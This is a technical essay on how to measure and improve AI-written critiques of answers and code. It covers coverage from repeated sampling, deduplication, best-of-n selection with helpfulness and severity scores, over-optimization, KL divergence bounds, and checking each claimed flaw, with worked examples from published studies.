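For most work on critiques, a discriminator tested on matched pairs should be the main reference. Each pair contains a flawed answer and a version that is identical except that the flaw is absent. This design limits stylistic cues, and the sound versions let the researcher measure the false-alarm rate. If the model writes out its reasoning and the researcher can read it, that reasoning is a good second reference, provided the researcher also collects it for the same sound answers. Activations are worth examining mainly when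 the weights are available and the first two references leave it unclear whether the model has detected anything.

Two references need similar false-alarm rates, or the one that flags answers more readily will appear to detect more. Reasoning either names a problem or doesn't, with no threshold to adjust, so the easiest way to match the rates is to adjust the discriminator's threshold until both references flag the same share of sound answers. The researcher can then count the flaws that either reference finds and, separately, the flaws that both find. The first count is the better estimate of everything the model can detect, but it also includes false alarms from both references. If each reference flags 5% of sound answers, the two together may flag up to 10%.

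Suppose there are 100 flawed answers. The discriminator detects 70 of the flaws and the reasoning names 50. They have 40 in common, so together they find 80. If critiques name 48 of the 80 and 34 of the 40, they cover 60% of the larger set and 85% of the smaller one. The 85% is probably too high, because flaws that both the discriminator and the reasoning find are likely to be the easy ones. The 60% may be too low, because some of the 80 may be lucky guesses. Reporting both figures is less misleading than choosing one. If critiques correctly name a flaw that neither the discriminator nor the reasoning found, as happened with CriticGPT, that flaw belongs in the larger set too.

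The two references also help the researcher decide what to do about a flaw the critique omits. If the reasoning names the flaw, the researcher can take the explanation from there. If only the discriminator flags the answer, drawing more critiques is worth trying. If many critiques still don't name the flaw, the researcher can fix only that flaw and score the answer again. If the score stays just as high, the discriminator was probably responding to something else.

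## Drawing many critiques of the same answer

If a model names a flaw in only one critique out of ten, a user who asks for a single critique will probably never hear of it. Asking for more improves the odds. Let p be the probability that one critique names the flaw. That critique misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent critiques all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them names the flaw is therefore

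coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If every flaw in a test set has the same p, this is also the expected share of flaws that at least one critique names. With p = 0.1, coverage is 10% for one critique, 34% for four, 57% for eight and 95% for 28. An extra critique helps only when all the earlier ones have missed the flaw, so the first adds 10 percentage points, the eighth 4.8 and the 28th 0.6. When p is 0.01, it takes 84 critiques to reach the 57% coverage that eight achieve when p is 0.1.

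Coverage counts a flaw as found if any sampled critique names it, even if dozens of the others are bad. It is therefore an upper limit on how many flaws best-of-n can find, and best-of-n with a poor selector can fall well short of it.

### Choosing the sampling settings

In their main experiment with human readers, Saunders and colleagues drew eight critiques of each summary, one each at temperatures 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. They removed duplicates, sorted the rest by helpfulness score and showed them to a labeler with their scores. Labelers could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

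Temperature controls how often the model departs from its most probable wording. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the next word decides what the critique will be about, and the model gives 80% to a word that leads to a complaint about length and 20% to one that leads to a wrong date. The probability of the word that leads to the date is 20% at T = 1, 6% at T = 0.5, about 1% at T = 0.3, and zero at T = 0. In this simplified case, one draw at each of the eight temperatures in the 2022 experiment would produce at least one critique about the date 34% of the time, compared with 83% for eight draws at T = 1, because the draws at lower temperatures mostly repeat the complaint about length.

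Higher temperatures also make all unlikely text more common, including nonsense. Saunders and colleagues believed that about 0.5 was close to the best temperature for a single answer, critique or refinement. The best temperature for eight critiques is presumably higher, because a selector can discard the bad ones and repeats of the same critique don't help the user.

A second choice is whether each draw contains one flaw or a list. The labelers in 2022 had instructions to keep each critique to one issue and to avoid broad remarks such as "This answer could be better". The researchers also tried a model that wrote several critiques at once. They thought it might produce fewer duplicates, which makes sense because the model writes each critique with the earlier ones in its context, but they went back to single critiques to simplify the setup.

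Selection is harder when each critique is a list of objections, as in CriticGPT's reviews, than when it is a single objection. A selector that can only keep or reject a whole list has to accept any false claims along with the true ones. With lists, n also understates the number of attempts at naming a flaw, since eight reviews with five comments each contain forty.

Some prompts fix the number of flaws the model must list. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations in industrial uses of language models, has the model identify exactly three flaws in its own draft so that it can't return an empty critique. But the model then has to invent flaws if the draft has fewer than three, and leave some out if it has more.

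The 2022 setup forced a critique differently, by putting the "Yes" into the prompt. Every critique in the training data followed a "Yes", so the model was never trained to answer a request for a critique by saying that the summary was fine. This is the right choice for studying latent critique ability, because a model that may decline will sometimes do so when it could have named a real flaw. CriticGPT's success on programs that a classifier had confidently passed shows that the yes-or-no judgement can be wrong.

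Drawing more critiques does harm when the answer is sound, because every critique is then mistaken and each one could mislead the reader. The coverage formula applies here too. If a reader would accept one in twenty of these critiques, eight independent ones give a 34% chance that the reader accepts at least one.

One published sample shows forced critiques of a good answer. The question was about three approaches to instrumental accompaniment in Bach's motets, and the answer listed all three in a single sentence. The answer's critiqueability score was only 0.178. After the researchers removed duplicates, three critiques remained. They were that the answer should explain "a cappella", that it should be a complete sentence, which it already was, and that its pronouns should be clearer, although it had none. The human reader rejected all three critiques.

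A model can still reject correct answers even when it is allowed to approve them. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of hardware designs, found that they rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs.

### Repeats among the draws

For the ten random samples in their appendix, Saunders and colleagues drew eight critiques per answer at a single random temperature and again removed duplicates. One answer described Noël Oakeshott's parents, her husband and their four children. The only objection in four of the eight critiques was that the answer didn't name the children. A fifth contained the same objection and supplied the names. These five had the highest helpfulness scores, from 0.921 to 0.948, so a labeler reading down the sorted list would have read the same objection five times before reaching a different one.

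Another answer, on the history of a church in Belfast, ended with a long account of its bells. Seven of the eight critiques complained about irrelevant or excessive detail, and the human reader accepted all seven. Counting accepted critiques would give seven successes, even though those critiques found only one flaw.

In a third sample, a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights misspelled "principles" as "principals". Five critiques remained after duplicates were removed, and all five were about that word, not the summary's accuracy. Two differed only in a final full stop, so the procedure evidently removed little besides exact copies.

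Some critiques recur word for word across answers. "The response includes extraneous information not useful for the task" appears in samples about the church, the coronavirus and a man found dead at a golf course. It may be true of all three, but a reader learns very little about an answer from a critique that fits so many others.

Repeated samples from the same prompt at the same temperature are independent, but they come from the same distribution, which may put most of its probability on one or two complaints and almost none on the rest. They also come from the same weights and the same passage, so a misunderstanding that causes one critique to miss a flaw will usually affect the others. When researchers put an average p over many answers into the formula, it overestimates coverage because the misses are correlated, particularly if some flaws are much harder to find than others. As a rough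 illustration, if eight draws amount to only three separate attempts, coverage at p = 0.1 is 27% instead of 57%.

Newer models have the same problem. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) tested seven open-weight models that process both images and text by having them critique photographs. The paper compares critiques of the same photo by converting them into vectors that represent their meaning and measuring the cosine similarity, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Three independently sampled critiques by one model had an average similarity between 0.797 and 0.967, depending on the model. Human critiques averaged 0.436.

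Removing exact copies does little about this, so a tool has to decide when two differently worded critiques make the same point. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of peer reviews, defines a claim as one distinct problem that a paper's authors would answer with one fix or one reply. A cause and its consequence count as one claim, and a long comment is split into several claims only if its parts need different fixes. By this rule, the eight critiques of the church summary contain two claims, the excess detail and a request to move a sentence.

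The misspelling shows why a tool should score critiques before it merges them. Three of the five critiques gave the right correction, but one proposed adding an "l" and another an "a". All five point to the same word, so a tool that merged them by keeping an arbitrary one could keep a wrong correction. The helpfulness scores separate them well in this case. The right corrections scored 0.584 to 0.730, and the wrong ones scored 0.127 and 0.151.

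### Showing labelers four critiques or eight

Earlier in the project, Saunders and colleagues tested how the number of critiques affects a human reader. Labelers had to find as many flaws in a summary as they could, with zero, four or eight model-written critiques to help them.

| Critiques shown | Critiques found by the labeler | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 6.27 ± 0.31 |
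| Four | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 5.82 ± 0.27 |
| Eight | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 6.26 ± 0.27 |

The first four critiques raised the average by 0.32, and the next four raised it by slightly less, 0.25. Labelers took no longer overall with eight critiques than they did working alone, probably because they saved about as much time finding and writing critiques as they spent reading the model's.

These figures count what labelers submitted, and a labeler who sees more critiques may also accept more bad ones. To check this, the main experiment included summaries that some labelers had made deliberately misleading, so they knew which flaw a careful reader should find. Other labelers found the intended flaw 45% of the time when shown eight critiques, compared with 27% without help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted labelers valid, and 73% of those from unassisted labelers.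 At least on these short texts, the extra critiques weren't mainly mistakes. Saunders and colleagues didn't try more than eight critiques in this comparison, and reading time must eventually rise as more are added.

### Repeated reviews of the same code

Code review gives better evidence on larger numbers of draws, because researchers can compare each review with problems that people have already identified. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. Half of the pull requests needed changes, with an average of 1.9 each, or about 950 in total, and the other half had no known problems. A language model checked which of the needed changes each AI review had identified.

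Five runs of the same model had only 27 identified problems in common. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that detection is partly a matter of chance. The runs are also correlated, because they overlap more than independent runs would. The best models found about a quarter of the problems in a single pass with the strongest review tool. If five runs had each independently found a random quarter of the 950 problems, they would have had about one in common (950 × 0.25^5 ≈ 0.9).

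The researchers then used the disagreement to improve the reviews. They ran the tool n times on each pull request and gave all n reviews to a model to combine into a single better one. When Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote and merged the reviews, recall, the share of known problems identified, rose from 13.9% for an ordinary single review to 30.4% for ten merged reviews. Precision, the share of reported problems that were correct, barely changed, going from 16.9% to about 17.1%, a figure implied by the published results. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 15.3% for one review, 20.5% for five and 21.9% for ten.

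More than doubling recall without losing precision is a good result, but ten independent reviews would do far better, since the coverage formula gives 78% at p = 0.139. Some of the shortfall may come from the merging step, where the model can drop a valid comment. A plain union of the reviews avoids this by keeping every finding, but that includes all the false ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which pools repeated readings of code, therefore reports the false-positive rate next to recall.

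Precision in *SWR-Bench* is low partly because the scoring counts a correct comment as wrong if no human reviewer raised the same problem. This shouldn't affect the comparison between one review and ten much.

Five merged reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a third less than a single review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a higher F1 score (20.5% against 19.4%). The reviews can run in parallel, so the only added delay is the merging, which took 13 seconds for five reviews and 24 for ten. Zeng and colleagues recommend five reviews because the gains shrink after that, while the cost keeps rising in proportion to the number of reviews.

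Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a less favourable trade-off in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, an industrial study of C++ code from a short-video service. Their test cases were code changes that had introduced faults and cost the company money. They measured how often the system named the fault responsible (the "key bug") and what share of its comments were irrelevant or wrong. The table compares one reviewer with three, all running on Llama 3.1 405B, after another call to the model merged their comments.

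| Code shown to the reviewers | Key bugs caught, one reviewer | Key bugs caught, three reviewers | False alarms, one reviewer | False alarms, three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines only | 8.9% | 13.3% | 86.2% | 96.7% |
| The function around them | 15.6% | 20.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| Code that affects the changed variables | 26.7% | 31.1% | 83.3% | 87.8% |
| The same, with more detail on values and called functions | 22.2% | 31.1% | 78.0% | 89.4% |

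Three reviewers caught more key bugs than one in every setting, but also raised more false alarms. The gains are small in absolute terms. The key-bug percentages are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests a test set of 45 cases. If so, three reviewers caught two more bugs in each of the first three rows and four more in the last. The rise in false alarms is more surprising, because the merging step should drop comments that only one reviewer made. Either the reviewers shared some mistakes or the model did not apply that rule strictly. A further validation step lowered the false-alarm rates but also removed some real bugs.

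*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark by the security company Snyk, helps explain why false alarms build up. Snyk had language models scan the same JavaScript code for vulnerabilities five times and compared their reports with its own scanner's. Across all models, the five scans together found 158 of the scanner's vulnerabilities, and 134 of these appeared in every scan. The models also reported 161 problems that the scanner had not. Only 22 of these appeared in all five scans, and 80 appeared in just one.

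Going by these counts, five rounds of scans produced more than twice as many unmatched reports as a single round, which averaged 71. The number of matched vulnerabilities rose by no more than 18%, from at least 134 to 158. Snyk has a commercial interest in treating its own scanner as the standard, and some of the unmatched reports may be real vulnerabilities that the scanner missed. Even so, when a model finds the easy flaws every time, further draws mostly add reports that somebody has to check.

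Repeated sampling helps more when the flaws are harder to find. *PROBE* (2026) compares bugs reported by coding agents with bugs that human maintainers fixed. A model's recall varied little across repeated runs, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, but the runs did not all find the same bugs. Pooling five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 gave a recall of 26.7%, higher than any single run. Keeping only the findings that appeared in all ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave a precision of 10.5%, also higher than any single run. More sampling can therefore help even when the score is stable from run to run.

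### Making critiques more varied

Raising the temperature can only bring out critiques that already have some probability. Another approach is to change the input between draws. Cursor's *building bugbot* describes an early version of the company's code reviewer that ran eight passes in parallel, each with the parts of the code change in a different order. The order doesn't affect whether the code is correct, but Cursor found that changing it nudged the model toward different lines of reasoning. Lu and colleagues instead varied how much of the surrounding code the reviewers could see. The two settings with the most context caught the most bugs overall, but almost every setting caught some that the others missed.

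Asking for several critiques at once also increases variety. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, the similarity between three critiques fell to between 0.597 and 0.791 when the model wrote all three in one pass. However, these critiques covered each of seven aspects of the photographs less often than single critiques did. Assigning each critique its own angle lowered coverage further, because each then dealt with only one or two aspects. This may be acceptable for best-of-n, where a narrow critique is fine if it identifies a flaw that the others miss. The relevant measure is therefore how much the three critiques cover together.

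Asking for a second critique in the same conversation seems to work less well than drawing a fresh one. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested this on 30 artifacts with about five known errors each. When a model reviewed its work in the session where it had produced it, precision was 26.2% and recall 28.3%. A second review in that session lowered both, to 21.0% and 22.7%. A review in a new session had the best precision, 31.5%, with a recall of 27.1%. The differences are modest, but they provide no evidence that asking a model to look again helps it find what it missed.

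The most direct way to avoid shared blind spots is to use more than one model, which *RTLReviewBench* recommends over resampling a single model. Different models still share much of their training data, so their errors overlap too, but selection can make use of the remaining differences. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an analysis of AI code review, summarises a 2025 study by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen in which several models wrote or repaired code. Voting tended to favour mistakes the models shared, while selecting for diversity achieved up to 95% of the gain that perfectly independent models would have offered.

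That finding concerns programs, but voting has a related drawback for critiques. After grouping similar reports, Cursor's early system discarded any bug that only one of the eight passes had found. This is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms, but it can also discard the rare, correct critiques that repeated sampling is meant to find. If each critique independently has a 10% chance of naming the flaw (p = 0.1), at least one of eight will name it 57% of the time, but two or more will do so only 19% of the time.

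## Ranking the critiques and keeping the best one

In best-of-n sampling, the critic writes n critiques of the same answer, a selector scores each one, and the reader gets the highest-scoring critique. Because the selector scores each critique on its own, it can choose one that appeared only once, whereas voting keeps critiques that recur across samples. Scoring takes little extra time because a model can process existing text much faster than it can write new text.

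The coronavirus summary in Saunders and colleagues' random samples, written for a passage about Los Angeles, is an example of one round of this with n = 8. The model's own helpfulness scores determine which critique is kept.

| Critique, in paraphrase | Helpfulness score | Human reader |
|---|---|---|
| The last sentence is irrelevant | 0.892 | Accepted |
| The article doesn't say the Navy ship is moving people away from hotspots | 0.779 | Accepted |
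| Some of the information is of no use for the task | 0.654 | Accepted |
| Much of the information is unnecessary | 0.514 | Accepted |
| The Navy ship is irrelevant | 0.507 | Rejected |
| Some facts have nothing to do with the question | 0.390 | Accepted |
| "This" is inaccurate and should go | 0.264 | Rejected |
| The first sentence should show what the city is working towards | 0.155 | Accepted |

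Best-of-8 keeps the complaint about the last sentence. The complaint is fair, because that sentence is about hate crimes, which are not a measure against the virus. Selection also avoids the two bad critiques, which a random draw would return a quarter of the time. But the reader doesn't see the second-ranked critique, which identifies a claim that the article doesn't support. That is the most serious problem on the list, and someone relying on the summary would rather know about it.

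Choosing the best critique depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated selector can still choose well. Best-of-n, however, always returns a critique, even when the answer is sound. For the answer about Bach's motets, it would have returned one of three critiques that the human reader rejected. A tool can avoid this by setting a minimum score, but then the scores have to be well calibrated.

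### What each selector rewards

The helpfulness score needs the simplest data, a yes-or-no judgment of each critique, and it filters out stock complaints quite well. In one random sample, about a story set in a world with an eighth day of the week, the model gave 0.790 to the critique that not everyone lives in all eight days. It gave 0.033 to a remark about unclear pronouns, which the human reader rejected.

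Its main weakness is that it may favor critiques that are easy to confirm over more important ones. A spelling correction, for example, is likely to score higher than a claim that the summary misreads a character's motives, because the claim is open to dispute. Saunders and colleagues warned that their helpfulness model might rank nitpicks above severe critiques. The same model also generates and scores the critiques, so if it has misread the passage, it may produce a mistaken critique and then give it a high score.

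A reward model trained on comparisons needs people to rank several critiques of the same answer. CriticGPT's reward model, which also guided its search, was of this kind. Ranking lets people weigh severity, clarity and correctness together, but they don't always agree on the result. The labelers in 2022 agreed on about 75% of comparisons between critiques, no more than on comparisons between answers. (They also ranked the helpful critiques during data collection, but the researchers didn't use those rankings.)

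Such a reward model learns the raters' weaknesses along with their judgment. If raters give obscure claims the benefit of the doubt when they can't check them, confident obscure claims will score well. Longer reviews may also score higher when raters care most about whether a review mentions a known bug. Comparisons show only that one critique is better than another, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the critique is valid.

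*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* describes a reward model for critiques that needs no human comparisons. The researchers already had flawed captions, human critiques of them and corrected captions. From these they built four kinds of training example, each with a yes-or-no answer to whether the critique is accurate and constructive:

| Caption | Critique | Correct answer |
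|---|---|---|
| Flawed | The human critique | Yes |
| Flawed | A statement that no edits are needed | No |
| Corrected | A statement that no edits are needed | Yes |
| Corrected | A critique with a deliberately inserted error | No |

The score is the probability that the model gives to Yes. Because "no edits are needed" counts as a possible critique, a sound caption has a correct candidate to select. However, a model could get all four rows right by detecting whether the caption is flawed and whether the critique asks for changes, without checking the changes themselves. A model that learned this would give high scores to almost any request for changes to a flawed caption, and best-of-n would have little basis for choosing among them. Adding flawed captions with mistaken critiques as a fifth kind of example should fix this.

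A severity score would address the preference for nitpicks directly. Saunders and colleagues didn't train one, although they thought it would help, and their labelers already marked severity on a suitable scale. The levels were minor, medium, major and critical, and each was meant to be about twice as severe as the one before, so one can count them as 1, 2, 4 and 8. A natural score for a critique is then

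expected severity = Pr[valid] × severity if valid.

Suppose the complaint about the last sentence of the coronavirus summary is minor and the one about the ship is major. If we treat the helpfulness scores as rough probabilities, the first complaint gets 0.892 × 1 = 0.89 and the second gets 0.779 × 4 = 3.1, so the complaint about the ship now ranks higher.

This score would instead favor alarming claims. A critical objection with only a 15% chance of being valid scores 0.15 × 8 = 1.2, which is more than any minor objection can score. The score also multiplies any overestimate of a critical objection's validity by eight. A severity score therefore needs a better estimate of validity than the helpfulness score does, and it suits tasks where somebody can check the winning critique.

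Severity labels may also be harder to learn from. For captions, the video researchers found that the probability of Yes worked much better than a rating from 1 to 5 that the model wrote as text. They suggest that the rating did worse because the model had to spread its predictions over five options, and because people gave most captions a 3 or a 4. Asking a severity model whether the flaw is at least major, and using its probability of Yes as the score, might avoid both problems.

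Having the selector write out its reasons first doesn't necessarily help. When the caption reward model wrote a critique before giving its score, it became worse at telling corrected captions from the originals. The drop was largest for descriptions of the scene, where accuracy fell from 91.0% to 72.9%, and smallest for spatial descriptions, where it fell from 91.2% to 90.7%. A mistaken critique probably makes the score that follows it less accurate. *ExecuCritic* found better calibration when the critique came first, but it was grading programs, where its critic may have been more reliable.

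### Revising an answer with the chosen critique

One can test whether a critique is useful by having a model use it to revise the answer. The test needs a control, because a second attempt may improve an answer whatever the critique says. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared revisions based on a critique with direct revisions, which the model made without seeing a critique.

For critique-based revision, they drew n critiques, kept the one with the highest helpfulness score and revised the answer once. For direct revision, they drew several revised answers and kept the one with the lowest critiqueability score. In both cases the model could keep the original answer if it had a lower critiqueability score than the revision, since revising a perfect answer can only make it worse. They then measured how often the result beat the original.

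The results were noisy. Revisions based on a critique appeared to beat direct revisions, but only when best-of-n chose the critique, and larger values of n seemed to help. Only the larger models benefited this way. The smaller ones gained almost nothing from either kind of revision, and when they had to accept every revision, those based on critiques were exceptionally bad.

Drawing eight critiques takes roughly as much compute as drawing eight new answers, and the two methods performed about equally well. The researchers found this mildly surprising because a revision may start from a poor answer, while a new answer starts from scratch. Drawing eight direct revisions and keeping the best was a stronger baseline than drawing new answers, and it may have done better than using critiques.

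The comparison puts critiques at a disadvantage in two ways. The selector for critiques has to choose before the revision is written, so it can't reject a bad revision, whereas the selector for direct revisions sees the finished text. Also, every critique-based revision in the training data used a human-written critique, but at test time the model had to use its own critiques, which people found less helpful. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that selection makes critiques more useful for revision, but it isn't evidence that sampling critiques is the best use of computation when the only goal is a better answer.

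*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* supports both conclusions with a larger set of comparisons. The scores below are BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of up to four words the caption shares with a human-approved reference. Compute is counted as the number of texts the model has to write.

| What the selector chooses among | Cost | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
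| New captions | n | 17.1 | 20.4 | 22.8 | 25.1 |
| Direct revisions | n + 1 | 16.2 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 21.2 |
| Revisions, each based on a separate critique | 2n + 1 | 15.5 | 18.5 | 20.1 | 21.0 |
| Revisions, each written together with a critique | 2n + 1 | 17.1 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 21.4 |
| Critiques, followed by one revision | n + 2 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 19.2 | 20.1 |

As in 2022, revising with a critique helped only when the critique was the best of several. An ordinary caption scored 17.1. Revising with a single unselected critique lowered the score to 15.2, while using the best of four critiques raised it to 17.8 and the best of 16 raised it to 20.1.

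The other methods scored higher for the same computation. Choosing among 16 critiques required generating 18 texts and scored 20.1, while choosing among four new captions scored 20.4. Sixteen direct revisions took about as much computation as 16 critiques and scored 21.2.

Differences of less than a point in this table could be noise. At n = 1, two of the rows describe the same procedure (one caption, one critique and one revision), but they scored 15.2 and 15.5. The researchers also tested an iterative method that repeatedly critiques and revises the same caption. Its first round, which is the same procedure again, scored 16.0. The method reached only 18.4 after 16 rounds, which suggests that repeated critique without a selector achieves little.

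New captions may have done best partly because they differ more from one another. A revision keeps most of the original text, so 16 revisions of a mediocre caption are fairly similar and give the selector less to choose from. BLEU-4 also rises little when a revision fixes one important detail, such as whether the camera moves left or right, because the fix changes only a few words. The researchers expect training on more critique data to make critiques more competitive.

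Another option is to score critiques by the revisions they lead to. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, define critique utility as the probability that a revision made with the critique beats the original answer. To estimate it, they had a model write five revisions for each critique. A second model compared each revision with the original twice, with the order swapped to cancel any preference for position. Each comparison counted 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the utility was the average of the ten results.

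Yu and colleagues used critique utility to train critics. They compared this with training on a language model's direct preferences between pairs of critiques. The table shows how often revisions beat the original answer in their tests, with GPT-4 as the judge and ties counting as half a win.

| Critic | Before training | Trained on preferences between critiques | Trained on critique utility |
|---|---|---|---|
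| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 70.8% | 72.3% | 81.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 73.5% | 73.5% | 81.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 75.8% | 72.9% | 84.3% |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7% | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6% | 73.8% | 78.8% |

Direct revision without a critique scored 72.6%, better than revision with three of the five untrained critics. Training on critique utility raised all five well above that level. This measure favors the method because the critics were trained to maximise nearly the same quantity. But the revised answers were also more accurate on benchmarks with known solutions, which is stronger evidence that the training helped.

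Selecting critiques by critique utility would take a lot of compute. Choosing among eight critiques would require 40 revisions and 80 comparisons, and a user who only wanted a better answer could keep the best of the 40 revisions instead. Utility can also rank critiques wrongly. If the judge is biased toward longer answers, a vague request for more detail could score well without naming a flaw. A critique that correctly identifies a bug the model can't fix will have low utility, even though it may be the most valuable critique for human oversight, because a person could act on it.

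Every revision test has this limit. Sampling 16 captions may produce a better caption than sampling 16 critiques, but a reviewer still wouldn't know what was wrong with the first caption.

### Over-optimization

A selector only approximates what the user wants, and drawing more critiques makes it more likely that one of the selector's errors will decide the winner. This problem is called over-optimization. The coverage formula describes it well because the formula applies to bad critiques as much as to good ones. If the selector greatly overrates a kind of critique that makes up 2% of draws, a set of eight critiques will include at least one of that kind 15% of the time, and a set of 28 will 43% of the time.

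Suppose that 10% of critiques name the real flaw, 2% make an overrated objection that scores even higher, and the rest score lower than both. Best-of-n then keeps a critique of the real flaw only if the n samples include at least one such critique and no overrated objections. The probability of this is 0.98^n − 0.88^n.

| n | At least one critique names the flaw | The winner names the flaw | The winner is overrated |
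|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 8 | 57% | 49% | 15% |
| 17 | 83% | 60% | 29% |
| 28 | 95% | 54% | 43% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 13% | 87% |

The chance that the top-ranked critique identifies the flaw peaks at 17 draws and then falls, even though coverage keeps rising. At 100 draws, best-of-n is barely better than a single random critique.

Safe nitpicks can be worse than this because they are common. If they make up 40% of draws and the selector ranks them above the real flaw, a single draw identifies the flaw 10% of the time, but best-of-8 does so only 1% of the time. Selection then does harm from the start, and the remedy is a better selector because no value of n will help.

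The experiments contain only weak signs of over-optimization. Saunders and colleagues also used the helpfulness and severity of critiques to choose among several answers. Choosing from four answers was consistently better than from two, but choosing from eight was possibly worse than from four. The data were noisy, but the researchers concluded that their critiques were not a robust way to judge answers. In the captioning study, the gains from selecting critiques shrank as n grew but didn't reverse by n = 16.

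### How far selection moves the critiques

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how far it moves the output from what the model would ordinarily write. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the selected outputs have become. For best-of-n, the standard expression is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. It gives 0 for n = 1, 1.20 nats for n = 8 and 2.37 nats for n = 28. Roughly speaking, the winning critique is typically 3.3 times as likely under best-of-8 as it was in a single draw, and 10.7 times as likely under best-of-28.

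The expression follows from ranking all the critiques the model could write by score, with u as a critique's position from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The winner, which is the best of n draws, lies below u only if all n draws do. This has probability u^n, so the winner's density at u is n·u^(n−1). The density for a single draw is 1, so the KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over winners, which equals log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u over winners is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

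The derivation doesn't depend on how good the selector is. For a given n, a perfect selector and one that favors nitpicks shift the distribution of critiques equally far, but in different directions. KL divergence can therefore indicate how much pressure n puts on the selector, but checking whether the selected critiques are good requires human judges or texts with known flaws.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. They list papers going back to 2020 that treat it as exact, including work by Stiennon and colleagues on learning to summarize from human feedback and a 2022 derivation by Hilton and Gao. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the selector prefers. Selection can at most double the probability of the preferred output for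 any n, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 8 the divergence is 0.67 nats, a little over half of what the formula gives.

The derivation above assumes that the draws never repeat or tie. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. For n = 8, every critique would need a probability well under 1/64. Long answers easily meet this condition, but short critiques often don't, as with the near-identical complaints about one misspelled word. If a critic repeats itself, 1.20 nats at n = 8 may be a considerable overestimate.

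*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way and extends it to a wider family of divergences. At one extreme of that family, the bound becomes log n, so best-of-n can make no critique more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw. If the critic names a certain flaw once in 10,000 draws, even a perfect selector with n = 28 will return a critique naming that flaw at most 0.28% of the time.

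Beirami and colleagues also showed that the winner of n draws beats a fresh draw with probability at most n/(n + 1), which is 89% for n = 8 and 97% for n = 28. (The limit of 1 − 1/(2N) in the 2022 experiment is higher because there the ordinary sample is one of the N candidates.) Going from 8 draws to 28 raises the win rate by at most about eight percentage points, measured by the selector's scores, while the bound on the divergence nearly doubles. They find that values of n below 1,000 give very good tradeoffs between win rate and divergence. But their win rate counts a higher score as a win, so it assumes that the selector is right. With an imperfect selector, the best n may be far smaller.

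The safest way to choose n is to test several values on answers with known flaws and have people, or a checker that played no part in the selection, judge the winning critiques. If those critiques get worse as n grows while the selector's scores keep rising, n is too large for that selector.

Showing more than one critique also helps. Suppose that, in the example with 28 draws, all the overrated critiques make the same objection. A tool that merged duplicates and showed the two highest-scoring distinct critiques would then include the real flaw 95% of the time instead of 54%. The reader would have to read a second critique and sometimes reject a bad one.

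## Checking each claimed flaw before accepting it

Choosing the critique with the highest score always returns a critique, even when the answer is sound. The alternative is to have the critic propose many flaws, check each one separately and accept only those the check confirms. A good checker would reject all three complaints about the Bach motets answer, so the reader would see none of them. If an answer had several real flaws, the reader could see them all.

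The method relies on flaws being easier to check than to find. A checker that receives the claim "this step divides by zero when x = 2" only has to examine one step of a long proof. The critic can also be wrong more often, since the checker should remove its mistakes. Without a checker, a critic tuned to find errors is hard to use. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), prompts optimised for error detection led models to wrongly flag up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Asking the critic to explain itself may not help either. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code even more.

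### How false alarms add up

Suppose, for illustration, that a checker accepts 90% of valid claims and 20% of invalid ones. If an answer has no flaws, every claim against it is invalid, so a single claim causes a false alarm 20% of the time. By the coverage formula, eight claims cause at least one false alarm 83% of the time (1 − 0.8^8).

Checking each claim three times and accepting the majority verdict reduces errors. If the checks are independent, an invalid claim passes with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%, and a valid one with probability 97%. The table gives results for other rules.

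| Rule for accepting a claim | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims accepted | At least one false alarm in eight claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90% | 20% | 83% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 10.4% | 58% |
| All of three | 73% | 0.8% | 6% |
| Majority of five | 99% | 5.8% | 38% |
| Majority of 15 | Nearly 100% | 0.4% | 3% |

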